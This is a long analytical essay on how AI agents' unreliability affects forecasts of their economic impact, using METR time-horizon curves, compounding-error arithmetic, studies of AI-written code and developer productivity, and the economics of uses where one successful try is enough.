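Better discrimination can help more here than higher accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and flags a fifth of its results as doubtful, including 95% of its failures, then 99.4% of the unflagged results are right. That is good enough to use them unchecked even where one error would cancel out the work saved on 100 tasks. This would take a discrimination score of about 0.92, and the best agent in the Princeton tracker has 0.75. With a score of 0.5, only 90% of the unflagged results would be right, and somebody would have to check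 them all.

Companies' use of agents fits this arithmetic. According to a 2026 survey that Witkin cites, 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Supervised use can still save a lot of time. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised trial in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, and the work took 2.1 times as long without an agent as with one. Nobody verified that the reproductions were correct, so the trial is better evidence of the time saved than of the quality of the work.

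### Will capability bring reliability with it?

One objection is that inconsistency should disappear as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep devising harder benchmarks as agents master the old ones. As long as agents sometimes fail, Narayanan's distinction between agents with equal scores still matters.

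The point about harder benchmarks is not very convincing, because a company that wants AI to process its invoices needs accuracy on invoices, which do not get harder when researchers write a new test. Accuracy on a fixed task can approach 100% while researchers move on to harder ones.

Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend in their early results continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability would then take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

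METR's fitted curves give a rough idea of how long that would take. On the curve for GPT-5, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. A tenfold cut in failures therefore takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the current 3.6 months each. The flatter curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 23 months. Going from 90% to 99.9% success on a kind of task requires two tenfold cuts, which would take roughly two and a half to four years. This estimate extends the curves well beyond the range in which METR trusts them, and it assumes that horizons keep doubling at the present rate. Still, it suggests that progress could be fairly quick even if each tenfold cut is as hard as the last.

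Witkin expects unreliability to last much longer. One reason is that steady gains on benchmarks have required exponential growth in computing, about 10,000-fold since 2022, which finance and electricity may soon limit. Another is that training by reward works best where a program can check the answer. Many of the low scores in the essay are weak evidence that unreliability will last, because they are averages on hard tasks and therefore measure capability. For example, the best coding agents resolve 44% to 49% of the tasks in SWE Atlas, but we can infer little from that about whether they would resolve the same ones twice.

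Two of the essay's other examples are more relevant. In one, researchers removed information that an agent needed and let it ask a simulated user for what was missing. Models succeeded at least once in three tries on 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but on only 4% to 24% when some was missing. GPT-5.5 has since raised the best result with missing information to about 29%. In the other example, Claude Fable 5 working in the coding tool Cursor wrote working code on 73% of tasks but secure code on only 29%. A company that tested only whether the code ran would have accepted most of the insecure work. However, benchmarks can now measure both failures, so AI companies can train models to avoid them. Neither failure has been measurable for long enough to show how fast its rate will fall.

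## Finding where a gradual gain becomes a sudden one

AI can suddenly become useful for a job even if its failure rate falls steadily. Most jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. This is the main argument for thresholds, and simple arithmetic shows how long such a change would take.

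### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^n. Over 100 steps, 98% accuracy per step gives a 13% chance of success, 99% gives 37% and 99.9% gives 90%. Going from 98% to 99.9% would add less than two points to the agent's score on a benchmark of single steps, but for a company that needs the whole task done, it would turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

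On a long task, the agent's chance of success depends almost entirely on the average number of errors it makes. Over 100 steps, that average is two at 98% accuracy and 0.1 at 99.9%. Success rises from 10% to 90% as the average falls from 2.3 errors to about 0.1, a 22-fold cut that takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate. The number of steps makes almost no difference to the size of this cut. A task with ten times as many steps needs another 3.3 halvings to become feasible, but its success rate rises no more abruptly.

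If the error rate per step halves every 3.6 months, matching METR's latest doubling time for horizons, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% in 16 months, compared with 31 months if the error rate halves every seven months. Only the faster pace would meet the first section's two-year limit for a sudden change in usefulness, and only if employers handed over the work almost as soon as agents could do it.

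Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the task can be 138 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.75% it can be 277. Each doubling in length needs half the improvement in accuracy that the previous one did. Accuracy on a test of short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

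The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, more than half the totals were wrong within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

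One reason was that a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers rewrote a model's earlier answers to include more wrong ones, its accuracy on the hundredth turn fell. Very large models did almost perfectly when their earlier answers had been corrected, but still got worse when those answers contained errors. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. They could also do far more additions in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

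Under the formula, those results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step. An advantage of 0.04 percentage points gives GPT-5 a horizon five times as long as Claude's. Keeping a running total is a very artificial task, and a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another, so 2,176 additions may not be 2,176 dependent steps. Still, the experiment shows that the compounding is real and that a change in training removed a flaw that had seemed built into the technology.

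### From steps to hours

Few office tasks come with numbered steps, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) measures tasks by time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This one-parameter curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve.

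In Ord's model, the horizon at success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

The factor of 69 between the 50% and 99% horizons is about six doublings. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, models reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they reach 50%, and 99.9% a year after that. In this model, unreliability delays high success rates but doesn't prevent them. Using the older doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that 99% success would come about four years after 50%, and 99.9% about six years after 50%.

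The delay depends on the shape of the curve. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k). A k of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, while with a k below 1 the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but k did not change with size. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong.

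The table applies the same arithmetic to four curves. The two METR rows extend METR's fits for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every row depends on the assumption that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1/69 | 22 months | 43 months |
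| METR's curve for GPT-5 | about 1/280 | 29 months | 57 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | about 1/1,200 | 37 months | 71 months |
| METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | about 1/6,000 | 45 months | 88 months |

We can't tell from existing data which row is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven, because the curves are nearly identical where there are many data points. They differ mainly at very high success rates, where there are few data points. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's type of curve, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

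Other sources of error matter much less. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had changed recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by less than 10%, which would change the 22-month delay by about two months. A reasonable reading of the table is a delay of two to four years at the current pace, or four to seven at the older pace.

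### Does an agent become more careful as it goes?

Hamilton and Ord read a k below 1 as a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the start of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this reading, because METR gives each task one length, so a falling failure rate may just reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. At a task length of one hour, 28% of attempts fail. Lengthening the tasks from nine hours to ten causes only 7% of the attempts that would have succeeded at nine hours to fail. The failure rate per hour seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each kind of task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on the kind with the ten-hour half-life.

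Zhao used repeated runs of the same task, which contain more information, to re-estimate k from METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For the five leading models in the older data release, the estimates suggested that failure rates rise. But these estimates assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's own experiments suggest that it may not be. The small model Qwen3-8B got 24 linked calculations right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (word fragments).

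A forecaster who wants the date at which agents reach 99% on day-long tasks mostly needs the overall curve, but a company needs to know why the long tasks fail. If tasks differ mainly in difficulty, the company can find the easy ones and hand them to agents years before the average task is ready. If length itself causes the errors, the company can split the work. When Zhao gave the second half of the 48-step task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task.

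### What would break the arithmetic

When errors cluster in the same tasks, p^n underestimates how many tasks today's agents complete and often overestimates how many the next ones will. An agent that is 98% accurate per step averages two errors per 100 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes 13% of 100-step tasks. If it instead makes 20 errors in one task out of ten and none in the other nine, it completes 90%. The remaining tenth are probably tasks it does not understand, and slightly better accuracy per step will not help it complete many of them. The success rate then starts higher and rises more slowly, so there may be no visible threshold.

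Self-correction also raises an agent's chance of success. Suppose the 100 steps are split into ten blocks of ten. At 98% per step, the agent completes a block 82% of the time. If a test catches every bad block and the agent gets a second try, its chance of finishing the whole task rises from 13% to 71%. A third try raises it to 94%. These figures assume that the tries are independent and the test is perfect. Some coding tasks roughly meet those conditions, but most legal advice does not. A good test can therefore let an agent reach a threshold more than a year sooner without any improvement in the model.

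Consistency that does not improve is the most serious problem for the view that unreliability only delays disruption. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions on 3% of tasks, however short they are. Its success rate can never exceed 97%, even if its time horizon grows. Hamilton suspects that even the best systems have a minimum failure rate like this. METR's curve cannot show one, because its formula makes the success rate approach 100% as tasks get shorter.

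METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, which is weak evidence against a floor on the failure rate. A 3% floor would barely affect results at 80% success but would make 99% success impossible. The Princeton team's finding that consistency improves slowly therefore doesn't refute the estimated delay of 22 months, but it is a good reason to treat that figure as the optimistic end of the range.

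### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether AI improves in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It collected many examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) pointed out that a model's general performance improves predictably with size, but its specific abilities may not. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

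Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Many of the tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. The same models improved smoothly on a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers.

In the addition example, if a right answer needs three correct digits and errors in each digit are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% imply per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is fairly steady progress, since the last step was also a 13-fold increase in model size.

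This is a good objection to the idea that something abrupt happened inside the models. The jump in usefulness can still be real, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing, as the tests are. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, and a program that is 99% correct may not run at all. But a draft report with one weak paragraph is still useful, so an agent that writes reports becomes useful gradually. To judge whether a use will arrive suddenly, a forecaster can ask how useful a nearly correct result would be to the person who receives it.

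The same reasoning explains why new abilities are hard to predict. At 90% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about three times in 100,000, and at 95% about six times in 1,000. A tester who tried the whole task 50 times at each level would probably record no successes at either, and so would miss that the error rate had halved. Only someone who measured accuracy on individual steps would see the warning.

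If people have already thought of a use, a forecaster who underestimates its number of steps tenfold gets the date wrong by only about a year at the current pace. But nobody measures the steps of a use that no one has imagined, so surprises will probably come more from those uses than from bad estimates for known ones.

### Sixty thousand judgements by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most thorough test of whether AI reaches ordinary work abruptly. It distinguishes crashing waves, in which models go quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them, from rising tides, in which they improve gradually on tasks of every length. Which pattern occurs depends on the success-duration curve, which shows how models' success rate falls as tasks take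 people longer. Improvement comes as a crashing wave if the curve is steep and as a rising tide if it is flat.

The team started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks that included all the information needed. The team had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

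Workers rated 60% of answers as acceptable without edits, about half as at least average work and 27% as better than average. Task length made surprisingly little difference. When a task took people ten times as long, the log odds of acceptance were 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. In about half of the 22 job families, including law and most health work, length had no statistically clear effect. Newer models were better on short and long tasks by about the same amount, as expected from a "rising tide" of gradual, broad improvement.

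### Why the slope matters more than the doubling time

Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's 3.6. Yet the same models' success rates rose slowly. These findings are compatible because, on a nearly flat curve, a slight rise in success moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a long way to the right.

If b is the drop in log odds for a tenfold longer task and D is the doubling time in months, then the log odds on a fixed task rise each year by

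b × log₁₀(2) × 12/D.

With a slope of 0.27 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, the log-odds of success rise by 0.36 a year, or about 9 percentage points for a model near 50%. With a slope of 2 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they rise by 2.0 a year. The table is for a task on which models now succeed 10% of the time. Its middle row uses a slope of 1.08, which Mertens and colleagues obtained from METR's data for all models together. The slope of 2 is illustrative, but METR's curve for GPT-5 alone has a slope of about 1.9.

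| Slope and doubling time | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 and 2.7 months | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| 1.08 and 3.6 months | 10% | 25% | 49% | 74% |
| 2 and 3.6 months | 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |

A worker in the bottom row would see AI go from nearly useless to succeeding more than four times in five within two years. In the top row, the same rise would take about 11 years. The slope also affects how long AI takes to go from 50% to 99% reliability: two to four years on the curves fitted to METR's tasks, but nearly 13 years at the pace in the top row. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will produce acceptable answers to 88% to 97% of such tasks, and they consider this an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

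So whether change is sudden or gradual depends partly on which slope describes paid work. The MIT study has a much better sample of occupations than METR does, but I would not assume its flat curve holds for long jobs. A tenth of its examples supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, yet very few jobs that long fit into a short brief and a 700-word answer.

The examples leave out most of what makes long work hard, such as opening files, dealing with other people and building on one's own earlier results.

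The durations are also the workers' own estimates, which most of them gave after reading the answers. Mertens and colleagues calculate that random errors in these estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to hide a slope as steep as METR's. That addresses careless guesses, but a "25-hour" example may still be a short question about a long job. The scoring probably flattens the curve too, because a worker can accept an answer with small flaws, whereas METR's programs usually cannot. The same difference in scoring divided the two sides over emergent abilities. Finally, the newest models in the study are from August 2025, before most of the growth in horizons from about two hours to 27.

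### A steeper curve inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses more recent data from real work at the company to estimate how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

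These gains equal about 2 log odds a year, the same as in the bottom row of the table and more than five times the MIT figure. The difference between the two groups of tasks implies a slope of about 2.3 in March and 1.5 in October. On this evidence, AI research at OpenAI looks much more like a crashing wave than a rising tide. But it is only one kind of work, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. Researchers also choose the agents' tasks, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

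Because the slope flattened, the 80% horizon grew much less than the 50% horizon. A line through the two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's data imply. If the 80% horizon kept growing at the rate estimated here between March and October, it would take about five years to reach three hours. But if the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising as it did over those months, it would pass 80% in about ten months.

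The shorter estimate deserves more weight because it extends a success rate that OpenAI estimated directly, while the 80% horizons come from extrapolating a line to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Another year of data should show which estimate is closer to correct. In October 2027, OpenAI's agents would complete about 84% of two-to-four-hour tasks at the recent pace, or about 55% at the pace of the MIT survey.

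## Checking the case of software engineering, where AI now writes most of the code

Software engineering is the first occupation in which AI has taken over a central task, writing code. Engineers pick up new tools quickly, few regulations slow them down, and tests catch many of an agent's mistakes. If occupations change abruptly once AI crosses a threshold, software engineering should already show signs of it.

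### How quickly AI took over the writing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, and more than 80% by May 2026. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic put Claude's share of "contributions" in September at over 90%, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Google's chief executive said AI wrote 75% of the company's new code in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. The change was smaller outside the leading companies. In early 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code.

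The best evidence of a threshold comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output stayed level for months, then rose sharply in late 2025 when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Earlier users of an autocomplete tool, whose model did not change, showed no such rise, so the jump probably came from the better model rather than from practice.

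Engineers describe a similarly fast change. One Anthropic employee began relying heavily on Claude about a year before the company's June 2026 account, and had written no code in the five months before it. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76% in six months. That is about 4.4 log odds a year, twice the pace estimated above for OpenAI's research agents. But another copy of Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over the period.

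None of this meets the first section's test for a sudden change in usefulness, which counts only work that employers let AI finish without a person checking each result. Engineers at Anthropic still direct the AI and review its work.

### What "90% of the code" leaves out

A 90% share could mean that engineers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much, or that total output is unchanged and engineers write a tenth of what they used to. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* therefore considers the share a poor measure of productivity. The prospectus also doesn't define "contribution", which Montoro notes could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes.

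The prospectus also reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic had put the increase at 8 times for the second quarter, and called even that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Useful work is unlikely to have grown almost sixfold from one quarter to the next.

The share and the volume are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90% of the code and the total was 45 times the 2024 amount, people wrote the other 10%, which is 4.5 times what they wrote in 2024. Engineers who have mostly stopped typing code did not write that much, so either Claude's share was nearer 98% or the two figures count different things.

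Many engineers never spent most of their time writing code. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time, an engineer could do 1.1 to 2.6 times as much work. A 45-fold rise in code could therefore come with a modest rise in output.

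### Trials, surveys and company records

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

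METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* wrongly describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. It went from a slowdown to a speed-up.

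METR thinks the new figures are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were missing:

- Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.
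- One developer completed none of the tasks that the trial assigned to be done without AI.
- People who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and people, using assumptions chosen to favour large effects, and got a speed-up of only about 20%. But the correction builds on effects the trial recorded, so it could miss much larger ones among people who did not take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration" but gives no figure.

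Company records avoid some of these problems. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Engineers who took up Claude Code or a similar tool from GitHub merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes) into the main code than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted through the four months, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. It was also in addition to any gains the engineers had already made from older AI tools.

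Surveys give much larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers and researchers, about their gains from AI as of early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The gap is partly because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. At Anthropic, the median of 130 research staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

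The estimates range from a 4% saving in time to a fourfold gain in output, and those that rely more on self-reporting are higher. Some of the gap must be real, because the surveys are more recent than the trials and Anthropic's staff had a stronger model. For ordinary companies in early 2026, I put most weight on Microsoft's 24%, since it rests on logs of what a very large group did. However, it measures merged changes rather than anything customers buy.

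### From code to releases to users

Demirer and colleagues followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version published for users.

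| Stage | Agents that work alongside the developer | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study for an eightfold rise in code and a 30% rise in releases, but those figures come from different columns. With all the tools, code rose 17-fold and releases rose 30%, so the correct comparison supports their argument better.

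The gain in releases may be smaller still. People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look useful. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that has nothing to do with AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker may help developers, but if that whole rise was bias, a similar bias could account for most of the increase in releases. The rise in commits from AI agents is far too large for such a bias to explain.

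Their explanation is that each stage needs both human effort and material from the stage before, and that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two cannot replace each other at all. If the two inputs count equally at some stage, an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26% if human capacity stayed the same. But once code is abundant, output rises in proportion to human capacity, so doubling the speed of review would double output. The same formula therefore accounts for the small effect so far and allows for a large jump if AI takes over the later stages.

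Users have seen even less change. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of them attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

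These counts of new apps leave out software that companies build for their own use, which matters because most software engineers work outside the software industry. They also leave out repairs, including ones that customers would have noticed. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

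These gains have to be weighed against some drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share, in which only 44% of the code agents wrote ended up in what users saved. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes have to finish software that colleagues half-built with AI, and that some open-source projects lose time to poor AI submissions.

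### Jobs and share prices

Several technology companies blamed AI for layoffs in 2026, and AI as Normal Technology examines the best-known cases. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Those cuts included 150 jobs in its augmented reality division, but if AI were replacing programmers, one would expect programmers across the company to go first. Intuit cut 3,000 in May, and its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it. New York State asks companies to say on their layoff notices whether AI played a part. By late May only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

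This is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by the spring of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the number of jobs, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that companies reduce staff mainly by hiring more slowly. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but that since ChatGPT appeared it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that held from late 2022 to mid-2026, there would be roughly 10% fewer of these jobs than otherwise, which is a substantial but gradual effect. The estimate leaves out the self-employed. It is also weak evidence about the threshold of late 2025, because most of the period came before coding agents could do much on their own.

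Investors reacted faster than employers, and in early 2026 they sold shares in software companies whose products they expected AI to replace. But a share price can fall suddenly without a sudden change in the business. A simple way to value a share is to divide its yearly payout by the difference between the return investors want and the growth they expect. If they want 9% and lower their growth forecast from 5% to 4%, the price falls by 20% at once, although the slower growth would take decades to have its full effect on the company. The sell-off shows that investors changed their minds about the future of software companies, but not that customers had started to leave.

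### Is software a precedent?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it passes some level of capability. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that people are accountable for. AI has already greatly reduced the time spent on building, so making that step instant and perfect would change little. They argue that the other two steps are hard to automate for reasons other than capability, since people move on to harder decisions once AI can make the easy ones. Most other professions are more regulated than software and should be affected less.

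This is a good answer to anyone who expects programmers to disappear once AI writes all the code. But people still review the work, so software has crossed the threshold for supervised use but not the much higher one for unsupervised use. The essay also concedes that companies cannot ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it because "today's AI is so unreliable". Better models could remove that limit on what AI can do. Demirer likewise told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't yet good at.

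Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company tested this review on past failures of its chatbot site and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Because it would have missed the rest, there is good reason to keep human reviewers for now. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that laws and professional norms can keep people accountable even when machines no longer need checking. That may well be wise, but it is a proposal about what society should do, and forecasters have to allow for companies and governments that choose otherwise.

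The precedent is also recent, which limits what it can show. Agents took over most of the coding at leading companies only in 2025 and 2026. Little disruption in the first year would be expected if technologies take decades to spread, but also if disruption comes suddenly once AI no longer needs supervision. The lack of disruption so far is evidence mainly against predictions of layoffs within months.

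AI companies report that their own output has risen. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it could soon reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), though the warning depends on expectations about future models. If companies with the best models and the keenest staff see large gains while others see 24%, the others may be behind, or they may have less of the kind of work that AI does well.

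The two readings differ on what will happen as code review takes less effort. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the amount of code will keep growing quickly while the number of releases rises slowly, and demand for engineers will hold steady or grow because cheaper software leads people to want more of it. They expect more engineers to work outside the big technology companies, supervising agents much as an operator supervises a crane. If the other reading is right, companies will start merging most changes without human review, and releases will then catch up with code within a year or two. Small firms would begin to do the work of large ones. Anthropic expects a 100-person company to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000 people even if models stop improving.

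A reasonable test is whether releases per developer double within two years after large companies let AI approve most of the code changes it writes. If they do, hiring is the next figure to watch, because it would fall well before layoffs appeared. If companies remove the human reviewer and releases still grow by only a fifth, the obstacle is deciding what to build or finding users, and better coding models will not help much with either.

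## Identifying uses where one success is enough

A company that ships software bears the consequences of its agents' mistakes, so it still pays people to review their code. Someone looking for a proof, or for a flaw in a program, needs only one attempt to work, provided they can tell which one did. Hundreds of failed attempts waste only time and money. Unreliability is therefore a poor reason to expect slow change in uses like these.

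### From 1% to 99%

The relevant measure for such uses is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. If the tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, pass@k is about 50% for 69 tries, 90% for 230 and 99.3% for 500.

This kind of use can also have an abrupt threshold. With 500 tries, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 90% as the chance per try rises from about 0.02% to 0.46%. A benchmark that allows one try per problem would show a gain of less than half a percentage point. If the log odds of success rise by 2 a year, as estimated above for OpenAI's research agents, this rise would take about a year and a half. At the same pace, an agent would need another 4.6 years to go from 1% to 99% on a single try. The pace may not hold so far from the data, but uses that need only one success could become practical years before uses that need consistent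 success.

The arithmetic works only under certain conditions, and the most demanding is a highly reliable way to check answers. Suppose an agent is right 1% of the time and the check accepts 1% of its wrong answers. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong. More tries do not improve this ratio, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the check can accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

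Tries also have to be cheap. If a try costs R to run and C to check, and succeeds with probability p, one success costs (R + C)/p on average. At the earlier figures of $3 to run an agent and $15 for a person to check its work, a success costs $1,800 if 1% of tries succeed. If a program can check the work for almost nothing, a success costs about $300. Either price might be worth paying for a new theorem, but not for a $60 office task.

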